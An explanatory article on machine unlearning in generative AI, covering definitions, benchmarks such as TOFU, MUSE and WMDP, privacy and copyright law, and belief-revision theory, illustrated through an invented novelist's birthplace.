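# Machine unlearning in generative AI: deciding what to forget, removing it, and testing whether it is gone

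## What machine unlearning is and why generative models make it hard

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen data, facts or abilities no longer influence it, without retraining it from scratch. Interest in it grew out of privacy law, above all the European Union's "right to be forgotten", and later spread to copyrighted text and to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Most current research concerns models that generate text, images or sound, particularly large language models. These learn from text scraped from much of the web and can repeat parts of it, such as a private person's phone number or a page of a novel.

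### Why there is no record to delete

If a database keeps a person's birthplace in a row, an administrator can delete that row. A language model instead consists of weights, often many billions of numbers, which together turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During training, a program calculates how a small change in each weight would improve the model's predictions on a batch of text, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats the process on the next batch, starting from the adjusted weights. By the end, a single sentence has affected a great many weights, and countless other sentences have affected each of those weights too. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, notes that an engineer who modifies one piece of information can therefore damage unrelated knowledge unintentionally.

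Overlap between features makes this worse. Each layer of the network represents its input as a list of numbers, which you can picture as a direction in a space with one dimension per number. A network that must represent more features than it has dimensions gives them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) applies the idea to people and things. Where two of them share directions, an update aimed at one also shifts the other.

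Until recently, the evidence that such sharing makes unlearning harder was indirect. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested it by training six small language models (254 million weights each) on English Wikipedia, varying how much each model shared. For some of the training steps, ranging from none in one model to all in another, they let biology articles change only a small reserved portion of the network. They then applied the same three methods for unlearning biology to every model. At an equal level of forgetting, the models that kept biology most separate lost only about a quarter as much on the remaining subjects as the most entangled model did, under two of the three methods. Under the third, the advantage was a factor of 1.3, with overlapping error bars. The models are tiny by current standards, and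 the special training may have changed other things besides the sharing, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that shared structure is itself a cause of the damage.

Early research on unlearning dealt mostly with classifiers, which pick a label from a short fixed list. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that unlearning might change a classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog", but the list of possible labels stays the same. Unlearning is harder in a language model because it can state the same fact in many ways, in reply to many different questions, and can also piece it together from other facts, so blocking one wording leaves the others available.

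### The basic terms, with one example

Hanne Orlovec, an invented novelist, was born in Trieste. A company has trained a language model on data that includes some pages about her, and she asks the company to make the model forget where she was born.

The forget set contains the training examples whose influence must be removed. In this case, they are the passages that give Trieste as Orlovec's birthplace. The retain set is the rest of the training data, including the passages about Orlovec's novels and all the text about Trieste that is unrelated to her. The retain-only model, which many papers call the retrained model, is the one the company would have obtained by training on the retain set alone. The usual standard for successful unlearning is that the unlearned model should behave as the retain-only model would.

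The obvious way to get that model is to train it. Text that never entered training cannot have affected the weights, so researchers often call retraining the "gold standard". But retraining is very expensive, prohibitively so for many of the largest models, and each new request calls for another run. A company could handle requests in batches, but it would still have to retrain repeatedly.

Exact unlearning is any procedure whose result has the same guarantee as retraining. The starting weights and the order of the examples vary between training runs, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. The formal definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. Write D for the full training data, F for the forget set, R for the retain set and A for the training procedure. An unlearning procedure U takes the trained model A(D) and the forget set F, and returns a new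 model. U is exact if the models it returns follow the same distribution as the models that A(R) returns. Agreement on a list of test questions is not enough, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*.

Approximate unlearning changes the trained model with the aim of bringing it close to the retain-only model, using less computation than retraining. In strict usage, "close" means that some measure of distance between the two models' distributions is proven to stay below a chosen bound under stated assumptions. According to Bogen and colleagues, nearly all such proofs concern models that assign labels, and they do not carry over directly to generative ones. Papers on language models use the term more loosely, usually for any short period of further training that moves the model closer to the retain-only model, and they rely on tests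 instead of a proof.

Even a model trained only on the retain set can reveal what it was supposed to forget. If the retain set contains an essay on the cafés of Trieste that mentions Orlovec as a local girl, the retain-only model may still answer "Trieste". By the definition this counts as success, since the forget set has no influence left, but Orlovec is unlikely to agree. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man from the training data and the model might still draw something that resembles him, because generative models generalise beyond the examples they have seen.

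Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning*, reject retraining as a standard when the aim is to stop a generative model from reproducing particular samples. They argue that retraining is expensive, that the retrained model may still produce those samples by generalising from the remaining data, and that different training runs give inconsistent results. In theory, the definition of exact unlearning already deals with the inconsistency because it compares distributions of models rather than single models. That is little help to an auditor, who would have to train many large models to estimate one distribution.

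Some unlearning requests come without a forget set. For example, nobody can list all the documents from which a model learned to find flaws in software. Xu and colleagues note that facts and abilities may come from unknown records, and that a convenient forget set can omit some of the documents that contributed. Whoever makes such a request has to state directly which knowledge or ability to remove and find another reference for judging success.

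That leaves suppression, which means making a model stop stating something that its weights still encode. If the company trains its model to reply that it cannot discuss Orlovec's private life, or filters the output, an ordinary user no longer sees the word "Trieste", but the association may be intact. A method that alters the weights does not necessarily remove more than a filter does. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that supposedly erased knowledge remained detectable in the weights. The knowledge resurfaced under further training, even on unrelated data, and the network tended to return to its original encoding.

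Suppression is enough for some purposes. A good filter may satisfy a company that keeps its weights private and only wants its chatbot to stop printing an address. But a filter is not enough if the company publishes the weights or tells Orlovec that the information is gone.

### From malware detectors to hazardous knowledge

Cauwenberghs and Poggio worked on this problem more than two decades ago for support vector machines, a type of classifier, and called it "decremental learning". The name "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang proposed in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* that systems should be able to forget data along with everything computed from it. Their reasons included security as well as privacy, since a security team may need to remove examples that an attacker has slipped into a malware detector's training data. People also want to undo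 mistakes. For example, a member of Cao and Yang's laboratory lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", and news about the show kept arriving on his phone after he had deleted the search.

Their method relies on sums. A simple spam filter, for example, might store only counts, such as 1,000 spam messages, of which 300 contain the word "lottery". To forget one of those 300, the operator subtracts one from both counts, leaving 299 out of 999, exactly as if the message had never arrived. Cao and Yang showed that many learning algorithms can take a similar form. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining without one polluted sample took over a day, while updating the sums took less than a second.

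A language model does not allow this shortcut. Its training is also a long series of sums, but each one depends on the weights that all the earlier ones produced, so taking an example out of one step alters every step after it. (Sharded training, which confines each example to one part of the training process, gets round this at a price.)

In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) sought a fast method instead of an exact one. They say they were the first to make language models unlearn particular sequences of tokens. Their concerns included the case of Iruda, a chatbot that had given out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Training normally lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the true next token a low probability. They instead raised the loss on the passages they wanted the model to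 forget, which is called gradient ascent. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than it reproduced, on average, text it had never seen.

This did little harm to general ability in models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with less harm in the larger ones. Forgetting many passages at once did substantial damage, but forgetting them in successive chunks reduced it. The criterion covers only the model's output, so it cannot distinguish removal from suppression, and unlearning may be harder than these results made it look.

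By 2024, the target had grown from passages to whole fields of knowledge. The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding prompts that get past the refusals. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued that removing the dangerous knowledge would address this weakness, because a user who got past the refusals could not obtain it from the model. This is much more ambitious than removing Orlovec's birthplace, which appears in only a handful of sentences. The knowledge needed to make a bioweapon has no clear boundary with ordinary virology, and the same lesson in computer security can help both defenders and attackers.

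### Three benchmarks

Researchers mostly compare unlearning methods on a few shared benchmarks, and three of them recur throughout the literature.

The Orlovec example could have come from TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors from seed attributes such as birthplace, birth year and parents' professions, and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. An experimenter fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model on all 4,000 pairs, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1, 5 or 10% of the data. Because the authors do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else, and to get the retain-only model, the experimenter just repeats the fine-tuning without the forgotten authors. The experimenter also asks about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts to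 see how much forgetting has damaged the model's other knowledge. None of the four methods the team tried worked well. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models. TOFU's setup is limited, though, because real personal data usually enter a model during its long initial training, mixed with everything else.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real text, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, with pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki as material that the model should keep. It judges a method by six criteria. Three reflect what the data's owner wants, which is that the model doesn't recite the text, can't answer questions about it, and shows no sign that the text was ever in the training data. The other three reflect what the company running the model wants, which is that the model stays useful and that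 the method can handle both large removals and successive requests. A model can fail the owner's third criterion by doing abnormally badly on a passage, because this shows that somebody has tampered with the model there. Of the eight methods tested, on models with 7 billion weights, only one avoided severe leakage of this sort.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests for hazardous knowledge rather than knowledge of particular authors or books. In its published form, it consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Publishing dangerous questions could spread the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove, so the experts who wrote them asked about its precursors, related topics and components instead. A good unlearning method should lower a model's WMDP score without changing its scores on general tests. According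 to Li and colleagues, a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

### The MUGen workshop

On 18 July 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted a one-day workshop in Vancouver called Machine Unlearning for Generative AI, or MUGen. The organisers wrote on ICML's *Machine Unlearning for Generative AI* page that common training methods only suppress unwanted outputs and leave the underlying knowledge open to extraction. The programme (ICML, 2025) covered open questions in the field. Sijia Liu of Michigan State University spoke on the opportunities and limitations of unlearning in language models, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic on why adversarial machine learning is "harder than ever", and Eleni Triantafillou of Google DeepMind on "What makes unlearning fail?".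 Shagufta Mehnaz of Pennsylvania State University spoke on robust unlearning, and Ling Liu of the Georgia Institute of Technology on the "bright side" and "dark side" of unlearning. A. Feder Cooper of Microsoft Research and the legal scholar Amy Cyphert of West Virginia University joined Carlini and Triantafillou for the closing panel. Peter Hase of Schmidt Sciences questioned how the problem is framed. His slides, *Beyond Retain and Forget Sets*, treat unlearning as rational belief revision, the theory of how a reasoner should change its beliefs when it gives one up. Hase asks what else should change if a model unlearns who was prime minister of the United Kingdom in 2020, such as its count of the men who have held the office or its answer about who was deputy that year.

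## Deciding what must be removed, and from where

Someone must decide what the model should lose before they can ask Hase's question about what else should change. The target could be a set of training examples, a fact, an ability or a kind of output. People often treat these as the same thing, but each needs a different test of success.

### A person, a novel and a weapon

Orlovec might object that the company used her data without a legal basis, or that strangers can learn her birthplace from the chatbot. In the first case, the target is the training examples, and retraining without them resolves the complaint even if the new model can still infer where she was born. Bogen and colleagues suggest that such inferences may not be a problem if the company had proper consent for the data behind them. In the second case, the target is the fact, and the complaint remains unresolved as long as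 the essay on the cafés of Trieste reveals it.

If a woman asks a company to remove pictures of her from an image generator's training data, it may not be obvious which pictures the request covers. It could include family photographs with other people in them, or pictures where she is only in the background. The company would also need machine-learning tools to find pictures of her, and those tools make mistakes.

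The owner of a copyrighted novel may object to the training itself, which fair use may or may not protect in the United States. If the owner objects to what the model writes, the thing to remove is a kind of output. US copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas, so a model does not necessarily infringe by revealing who the murderer is. It may infringe if it writes something "substantially similar" to the novel. Courts have no formula for judging similarity, and they make room for parody, so no engineer can write a filter that draws the line where a judge would. Removing the novel from the training data does not draw that line either. The model may lose what it needs to write a lawful parody, but still be able to produce a close copy because other works in the data quote or imitate the novel.

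A company accused of copying a novel cannot safely use unlearning to show that the novel was not the cause. Even if it retrains without the novel and the new model writes much the same passage, other copies and derivative works may remain in the data, so Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect. If the new model writes a different passage, the novel's owner cannot safely conclude that the novel was the cause, because two models trained on identical data can give quite different outputs.

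In Houghton's *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (2026), Chris Castle of the site MusicTechPolicy warns musicians that a promise in a licensing deal to leave their songs out of future training does not prove that an existing model has forgotten them.

With weapons, the aim is to remove an ability. A developer can drop some discrete items from the data, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But formulas for toxic molecules can be derived from high-school chemistry, which hardly anyone wants to remove from a model. The ability also depends on the user. Someone who already has a recipe may only need the model to explain a single reaction, which is harmless by itself. A useful specification therefore has to state what kind of user should get no meaningful help, and with what.

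### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues base their argument on the difference between removing data from training and suppressing outputs. They consider both aims reasonable, but achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. Their paper appeared in the position-paper track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and relies on definitions and examples rather than experiments.

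Suppression doesn't amount to removal. If a statute requires a company to take certain data out of training, the company can't comply by adding a filter, however well the filter works.

A model can also produce content that was not in its training data, because it learns patterns across many examples and can combine them. Gray and Smith (2025) give a simple example in *Technologist Roundtable*. If one sentence in the data says that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday and another says that John's house is in Washington, the model can place Lucy in Washington on Saturday, though no document does. They call this latent information, as opposed to observable information, which somebody could find and delete. Bogen and colleagues describe a case from a real system. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which included no unlicensed copyrighted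 images of Mickey Mouse. It still draws something much like him when asked, because the pictures include people's own photographs of him, for example from Disney World.

Users can also reintroduce removed information through their prompts, because a model's answer depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Shumailov and colleagues named this "ununlearning". In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer has retrained a model without a man's data, but a user enters his address and other details about him, and the model infers his state of health from what it learned from many similar people.

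How much this matters depends on the target. A user who pastes in an article that gives Orlovec's birthplace learns nothing new from the model. The problem is more serious with weapons, because a user may already have the relevant scientific papers and need only help understanding them. However, the developer wants to keep the model's general ability to explain difficult papers.

Bogen and colleagues also point out that controlling a model's outputs does not control how people use them, since someone can use an innocent answer to do harm. They add that removal and suppression both tend to affect things nobody meant to target. To stop a model from drawing Mickey Mouse, a developer might have to make it forget other cartoon mice too. Even full retraining doesn't avoid this, because someone must first choose which examples to leave out.

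Most of this argument would hold even if algorithms improved, because it concerns the aims of unlearning. The researchers also predict that technical methods are unlikely to improve much soon, but the rest of their argument does not depend on that forecast.

### What the law asks

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people demand that a company delete their personal data, with exceptions such as the public interest. Bogen and colleagues say it is still very much open to debate whether Article 17 covers trained models, although researchers often assume that it does. They add that it would be extreme to read the article as requiring a company to destroy a whole model because one person asked.

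The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the EU's national privacy regulators consistent, gave a partial answer in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). Regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, even unintentionally. Regulators have to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. If Orlovec's company trained its chatbot to refuse questions about her, but a common trick still got the answer out, the model would presumably not count as anonymous.

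If a company trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, and can show that running it involves no personal data, the original breach should not affect the model's later use. Otherwise the company remains legally exposed, and another business that deploys the model should check how the developer made it. The law firm Fox Rothschild, in *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), lists remedies ranging from a fine to erasure of the dataset or even the model, if that is proportionate.

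In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) and took comments until 30 October. The draft concedes that, with current technology, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. Most of the measures it recommends therefore apply before training, such as skipping sites that hold sensitive information, letting people opt out before collection, and replacing names with placeholders.

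Enforcement has a mixed record. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but Xu and colleagues report that the decision was set aside after a court challenge.

In California, people can ask a business to delete personal information it has collected. The business has 45 days to respond, or 90 with an extension, which is ample time to delete database records but hardly enough to retrain a large model. A 2024 amendment, Assembly Bill 1008, made clear that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. According to Bogen and colleagues, California's regulators also treat inferences about a person as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile, so the law can cover facts that were inferred and never entered into a database.

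### Whether a reasonable effort is enough

If no method can guarantee both removal and suppression, Bogen and colleagues suggest that regulators might still expect a company to remove the data it can find and suppress related outputs, but not seek massive fines if something similar still appears. They point to a 2019 case in which the EU's highest court required Google to keep certain links out of search results in member states, but not necessarily to delete the underlying information. Google's measures only had to "seriously discourage" users from reaching the links.

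*Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026) also treats unlearning as a partial remedy, to be used alongside collecting less data. It proposes exact or certified methods for legally significant requests and cheaper filters for everyday use, with stronger remedies for greater harms.

A company that relies on its "legitimate interest" in scraping must show that people's rights do not outweigh that interest, and safeguards can tip the balance in the company's favor. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary on the EDPB draft from the law firm blog Privacy World, objects that an output filter leaves the data in the weights, so the test rewards the company's effort instead of measuring the effect on people. It also rejects the comparison with search engines, arguing that Google can verifiably remove one link for one person, while nobody can do the equivalent in a trained model.

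This objection is strong once a company publishes a model's weights, but it goes too far when the weights stay private, because a working filter then does reduce the harm. Bogen and colleagues expect that regulators would judge suppression by how hard it is to extract the information afterwards, which would at least tie "reasonable effort" to a testable result.

### What researchers told regulators in July 2025

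On 17 July 2025, the day before the MUGen workshop, the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, brought data protection regulators from around the world together with four academic researchers. *Highlights from FPF's July 2025 Technologist Roundtable* (2025) names the researchers as A. Feder Cooper, Ken Ziyu Liu, Weijia Shi and Pratyush Maini. Maini led the work on TOFU. Cooper and Liu co-wrote the paper with Bogen, so where the meeting agreed with that paper, it adds little independent support.

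The regulators heard that developers did not routinely use either exact or approximate unlearning, and Gray and Smith record that the group agreed on this. Most developers relied on filters instead, partly because of the cost of unlearning and partly because it could damage the model. For example, unlearning facts about bioweapons may affect a model's ability in science and even in essay writing.

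A possible compromise is to save up removal requests until the next scheduled retraining. One expert thought companies would hesitate to do this because removing a lot of data at once could make the model worse. Another pointed out that as model families mature, developers may update an existing base model instead of training a new one, so the scheduled retraining might never happen.

Finding the data to remove is also hard. A developer could train a classifier to find every passage from the first Harry Potter book in a training set, but doing the same for every copyrighted book may not be feasible. Addresses are hard to find because people write the same one in many ways. The experts wanted the test to match the aim, so a copyright test would check whether the model reproduces the text, and a privacy test would check whether it reveals the fact in any wording.

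The experts did not agree on everything. At least one argued that regulators should care about what a model stores as well as what it normally outputs, because users can get around filters. Another suggested looking beyond unlearning, for instance by paying or crediting people for their data.

### Deleting from the rest of the system

A deployed chatbot also draws on and stores information outside its weights. Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer and add what they find to the prompt, which is called retrieval. Agents, which use a model to carry out tasks over many steps, often keep notes on earlier conversations. Deployed systems also keep logs and caches of recent answers.

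Suppose the company retrains its model perfectly but leaves an interview with Orlovec in its search index. The chatbot finds the interview and answers "Trieste". If the company clears the index but later fine-tunes the model on old chat logs, it may teach the model the fact again. An agent may also have saved a summary of the interview in its memory, and deleting the interview doesn't delete the summary. That summary may never have been in any training data, so the company can't find it by looking for a forget set.

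Xu and colleagues propose that an operator list every route by which the information could come out or come back, and test each one. The removal passes only if the influence remaining stays below a limit set in advance for every combination of route, access or attack condition, and time since the removal. The system must also remain useful enough, and its unrelated behaviour must not change too much. Because a single bad route is enough to fail, a good result on the model alone is weak evidence that the whole system passes. If another company has received the information, its acknowledgement of the removal request doesn't show that it has deleted anything.

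Suppressing information can require keeping an extra copy of it. A filter may need a record of Orlovec's birthplace to block it. Facebook had the same problem when it asked people to upload intimate pictures of themselves so that it could recognise those pictures and remove them from its platform.

Agents make the problem larger because they can read email and private messages, including those of people who have never used the agent. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the EU's lead privacy regulator for many large technology companies, announced that several companies had planned to train models on such messages but had committed not to (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*). This should keep the messages out of the weights, where they would be hardest to delete, but it does not remove them from an agent's memory.

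### A checklist for the specification

Before choosing a method, whoever is responsible should be able to answer these questions in writing:

1. Who is making the request, and who has the authority to approve it?
2. Is the target a set of training examples, a fact, an ability or a kind of output, and what complaint or risk lies behind it?
3. Where does the target end? Name some borderline cases, such as a family photograph or a parody, and what the model must keep.
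4. What is the standard of comparison: a retain-only model, or, if there is no forget set, some other stated reference?
5. Which parts of the system hold the information or could restore it, and which of them can the company inspect?
6. Who might try to recover it, with access to what, and how much leakage is tolerable?
7. How long must the removal last, and which later updates call for a new test?
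8. Which related answers should change along with the target?

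## Working out what the model should say after forgetting

Once a company has agreed to remove the fact that Hanne Orlovec was born in Trieste, it still has to decide what its model should say when someone asks where she was born. The model could refuse to answer, say it doesn't know, name a random city, or make its best guess from the other information it has. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied a closely related problem since the 1980s under the name belief revision, a theory that Hase applies to unlearning.

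### Giving up a belief without adopting another

The dominant theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It treats a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that is closed under logic, which means that K contains everything that follows from it. On this account, someone who believes that Orlovec was born in Trieste and that Trieste is a port also believes that Orlovec was born in a port. Because nobody reasons this perfectly, the philosopher Isaac Levi took K to contain what a person is committed to believing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains.

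K can change in three ways. Expansion, written K + p, adds a sentence p with all its consequences and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and adds nothing. Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever contradicts it. Levi defined revision as a contraction followed by an expansion, K * p = (K ÷ not-p) + p. To come to believe that Orlovec was born in Vienna, the reasoner first gives up the belief that she wasn't, then adds the belief that she was.

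Unlearning corresponds to contraction, which removes a belief without adding another. If the model answers "Vienna" afterwards, it has replaced the old belief with a new one, which is a revision that nobody requested. The aim, as Hase puts it, is "appropriate uncertainty" about the claim.

AGM contraction obeys six postulates. Suppose the reasoner gives up p, the belief that Orlovec was born in Trieste.

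- Closure: K ÷ p is closed under logic too. If she still believes that Trieste is a port and that Orlovec writes novels, she still believes both together.
- Success: p is gone, unless it is a logical truth. Given Closure, this means that nothing left may imply p. If the reasoner also believes that Orlovec was born in the same city as her brother, and that he was born in Trieste, she must give up one of those beliefs as well.
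- Inclusion: K ÷ p contains nothing that was not already in K, so Vienna does not appear.
- Vacuity: if the reasoner never believed p, nothing changes. A request to forget that Orlovec was born in Oslo has no effect.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent sentences get the same treatment, so it makes no difference how the request words the belief.
- Recovery: K is contained in (K ÷ p) + p. If the reasoner later adds p back, she regains everything she lost with it.

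These postulates do not determine which of the two beliefs about the brother should go. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment", roughly how useful they are for inquiry, and giving up the least entrenched. For instance, a single fact should usually be given up before a law of nature. But somebody has to supply the ranking, so the company cannot use AGM alone to decide which related answers should change along with the birthplace.

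### The disputed postulate

Recovery is meant to prevent needless losses, and in simple cases it seems right. If you stop believing that you have a dollar in your pocket and then find it, you regain all your original beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder case. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then tells him that the book is a novel, so he stops believing that she had a child at all. Later, a reliable source tells him that she did have a child. Recovery now requires him to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, though his only source for this was the novel. This requires him to have kept the belief "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" all along.

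This would be a serious flaw in an unlearned model. Suppose the model learned about Orlovec's son and daughter from one interview, and the company makes it forget that she has children. If the model satisfied Recovery, a user who mentioned that Orlovec has a child would restore what the model had learned about her son and daughter.

Belief bases avoid the problem. A belief base lists only the beliefs that someone holds independently, and any other belief is held only because it follows from those. If a base contains "the coin was tossed" and "the coin landed heads", then giving up the toss means giving up heads too, and adding the toss back does not restore heads. The choice also affects what leaks, because AGM permits a reasoner with a logically closed set to forget that Orlovec was born in Trieste but still believe that the birthplace was a port, whereas a reasoner with a base loses the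 belief about the port too if it was only ever a consequence of the one about Trieste.

Two people can hold the same beliefs for different reasons. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob infers the second from the first because he believes Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party is opposed, Abe still expects Smith's vote and Bob does not. Likewise, two language models that give identical answers could need to give different ones after forgetting the same thing, depending on which training examples support those answers.

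Theorists have also tried to drop Recovery while keeping logically closed sets. The most plausible attempt, severe withdrawal, ties unrelated beliefs together. If a scholar believes that her car is outside the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then under severe withdrawal at least one of these beliefs can't be removed without also removing the other. Finding a better operation is still an open problem.

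A training set is more like a belief base than a closed set, since it contains the sources from which the model learns everything else. Retraining without the forget set resembles contracting the base, except that retraining leaves out only the examples in the forget set, while contraction removes enough items that the rest no longer imply the belief. If an essay in the retain set still reveals Trieste, the retrained model violates Success. AGM contraction is therefore the better ideal when the goal is to remove a fact, and the retain-only model is better when the goal is to remove data.

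### Forgetting when belief comes in degrees

Beliefs in AGM are all or nothing, while a language model gives every possible answer a probability. Bayesian theory handles degrees of belief, but its standard rule, conditionalization, covers only learning. When a reasoner learns L, her new degree of belief in any claim P is her old degree of belief in P given L:

new(P) = old(P and L) / old(L)

If she was already certain of P, then old(P and L) equals old(L), so her new probability for P is still 1. Nothing she learns can lower it. The rule also has no step for losing evidence, so by this standard anyone who forgets something is irrational.

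The philosopher Frank Arntzenius devised an example in which a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains if a fair coin lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. At the gate, guardians replace the memories of anyone who came by sea with memories of the mountains. Suppose the coin lands heads and the traveller, on the mountain path, is certain that it did. Once she is inside, her memories are genuine, but she would have the same ones if she had come by sea. Arntzenius concluded that her confidence in heads should fall back to one half, while conditionalization keeps it at 1.

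A rule that gives Arntzenius's answer comes from Titelbaum (2007), in *Unlearning What You Have Learned*. He calls it Generalized Conditionalization. Take an earlier time t and a later time u. Let G stand for all the certainties the reasoner has gained between them, and L for all those she has lost. The rule is:

D_u(P given L) = D_t(P given G)

Here D_t and D_u are her degrees of belief at the two times, and the rule applies only if D_t(G) and D_u(L) are above zero. When she has lost nothing, it reduces to ordinary conditionalization. In Shangri-La, the traveller gains the certainty of heads after the toss and has lost it again once she is inside the gate, so the time before the toss and the time inside the gate do not differ in any relevant way. Her degree of belief in heads must therefore return to one half, as D'Alfonso (2014) works out in a review of Titelbaum's book *Quitting Certainties*.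 The calculation needs a state of belief that did not depend on the lost evidence. Her time on the mountain path is not enough, because comparing with it shows only that heads is certain given heads.

Smith (2013), also reviewing *Quitting Certainties*, raises the problem of gradual forgetting. A man rolls a six, and a year later he has forgotten the result. Generalized Conditionalization correctly returns his degree of belief from 1 to 1/6. But memories fade slowly, and the rule seems to require a sudden drop as soon as he stops being certain. Smith accepts that the rule may still work for a few well-chosen snapshots, and a company that compares its model before and after unlearning needs only those.

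Others reject Arntzenius's verdict. Schwarz argues that a traveller on the mountain path who wants her later beliefs to be accurate should plan to stay confident that she came by the mountains. This is a good objection if accuracy is the aim, but Orlovec is asking the company to make its model less accurate about her.

Titelbaum's comparison is awkward to apply to a language model because training mixes the forget set with everything else, so there is usually no saved copy that has seen all of the retain set and none of the forget set. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* surveys a related family of rules that fits better. In a common version, the reasoner has an initial set of degrees of belief, the "ur-prior", and at each moment conditions it on the evidence she has then. When she forgets something, she conditions the ur-prior again on the evidence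 that remains.

### The answer that the remaining data support

The same idea, applied to models, is the starting point of Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*. They write p_D(y | q) for the probability that the trained model gives answer y to question q, and p_R(y | q) for the probability that the retain-only model would give it. They call p_R the retain-only posterior and treat it as the correct target for unlearning. (The word "posterior" is borrowed from Bayesian theory, although ordinary training is not literally Bayesian updating.)

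Suppose the trained model answers "Trieste" with probability 0.98, and a model trained only on the retain set, which includes the essay on the city's cafés, would do so with probability 0.4. Then the probability after unlearning should be 0.4. The unlearned model should refuse, guess uniformly, or give "Trieste" a probability near zero only if the retain-only model would do the same.

Forgetting should also change some answers that nobody asked to remove. If a user asks for novelists from Trieste, the model should presumably name Orlovec less often. AGM needs a ranking of beliefs to determine these indirect changes, but here the remaining data determine them.

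Georgiev, Park and colleagues point out that a perfect unlearning method would raise the model's loss on a forgotten passage only by a limited amount, whereas plain gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Perfect unlearning might hardly raise the loss on a Harry Potter line such as "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more", because other books contain similar sentences.

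### The cost of suppressing a supported answer

Many methods instead pick a set of answers, A, and push its total probability down to a small value α or below. Let ρ be the probability that the retain-only model assigns to A. Cong and colleagues prove that if α is less than ρ, the resulting distribution differs from the retain-only posterior by at least ρ − α in total variation.

Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of answers. The retain-only model assigns the set A probability ρ and the unlearned model assigns it at most α, so the total variation between them is at least ρ − α.

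In Orlovec's case, let A contain every answer that reveals Trieste, so ρ is 0.4, and suppose the company forces these answers down to 0.05. The total variation distance is then at least 0.35. A second bound uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of p_R divided by the new model's probability, over answers drawn from p_R. Sorting the answers into just two groups, those in A and the rest, can never increase this divergence. It is therefore at least

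0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.05) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.95) ≈ 0.832 − 0.276 ≈ 0.56 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. If the company reduced A to zero, the total variation bound would rise only to 0.4, but the divergence would be infinite because the model would assign zero probability to a supported answer.

Training a model to refuse 95% of the time is a special case of suppression, because it limits all other replies combined to 5%. If the retain-only model would have refused 10% of the time, the distance between the two models' output distributions is at least 0.85.

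The theorem measures how far suppression departs from the retain-only posterior. That distance matters only if the posterior is the right target. If Orlovec's complaint is that strangers can learn her birthplace, she wants the probability of "Trieste" near zero whatever the essay suggests, and a distance of 0.35 is simply a consequence of giving her that. For knowledge about weapons, there may be no forget set and so no retain-only posterior to measure from.

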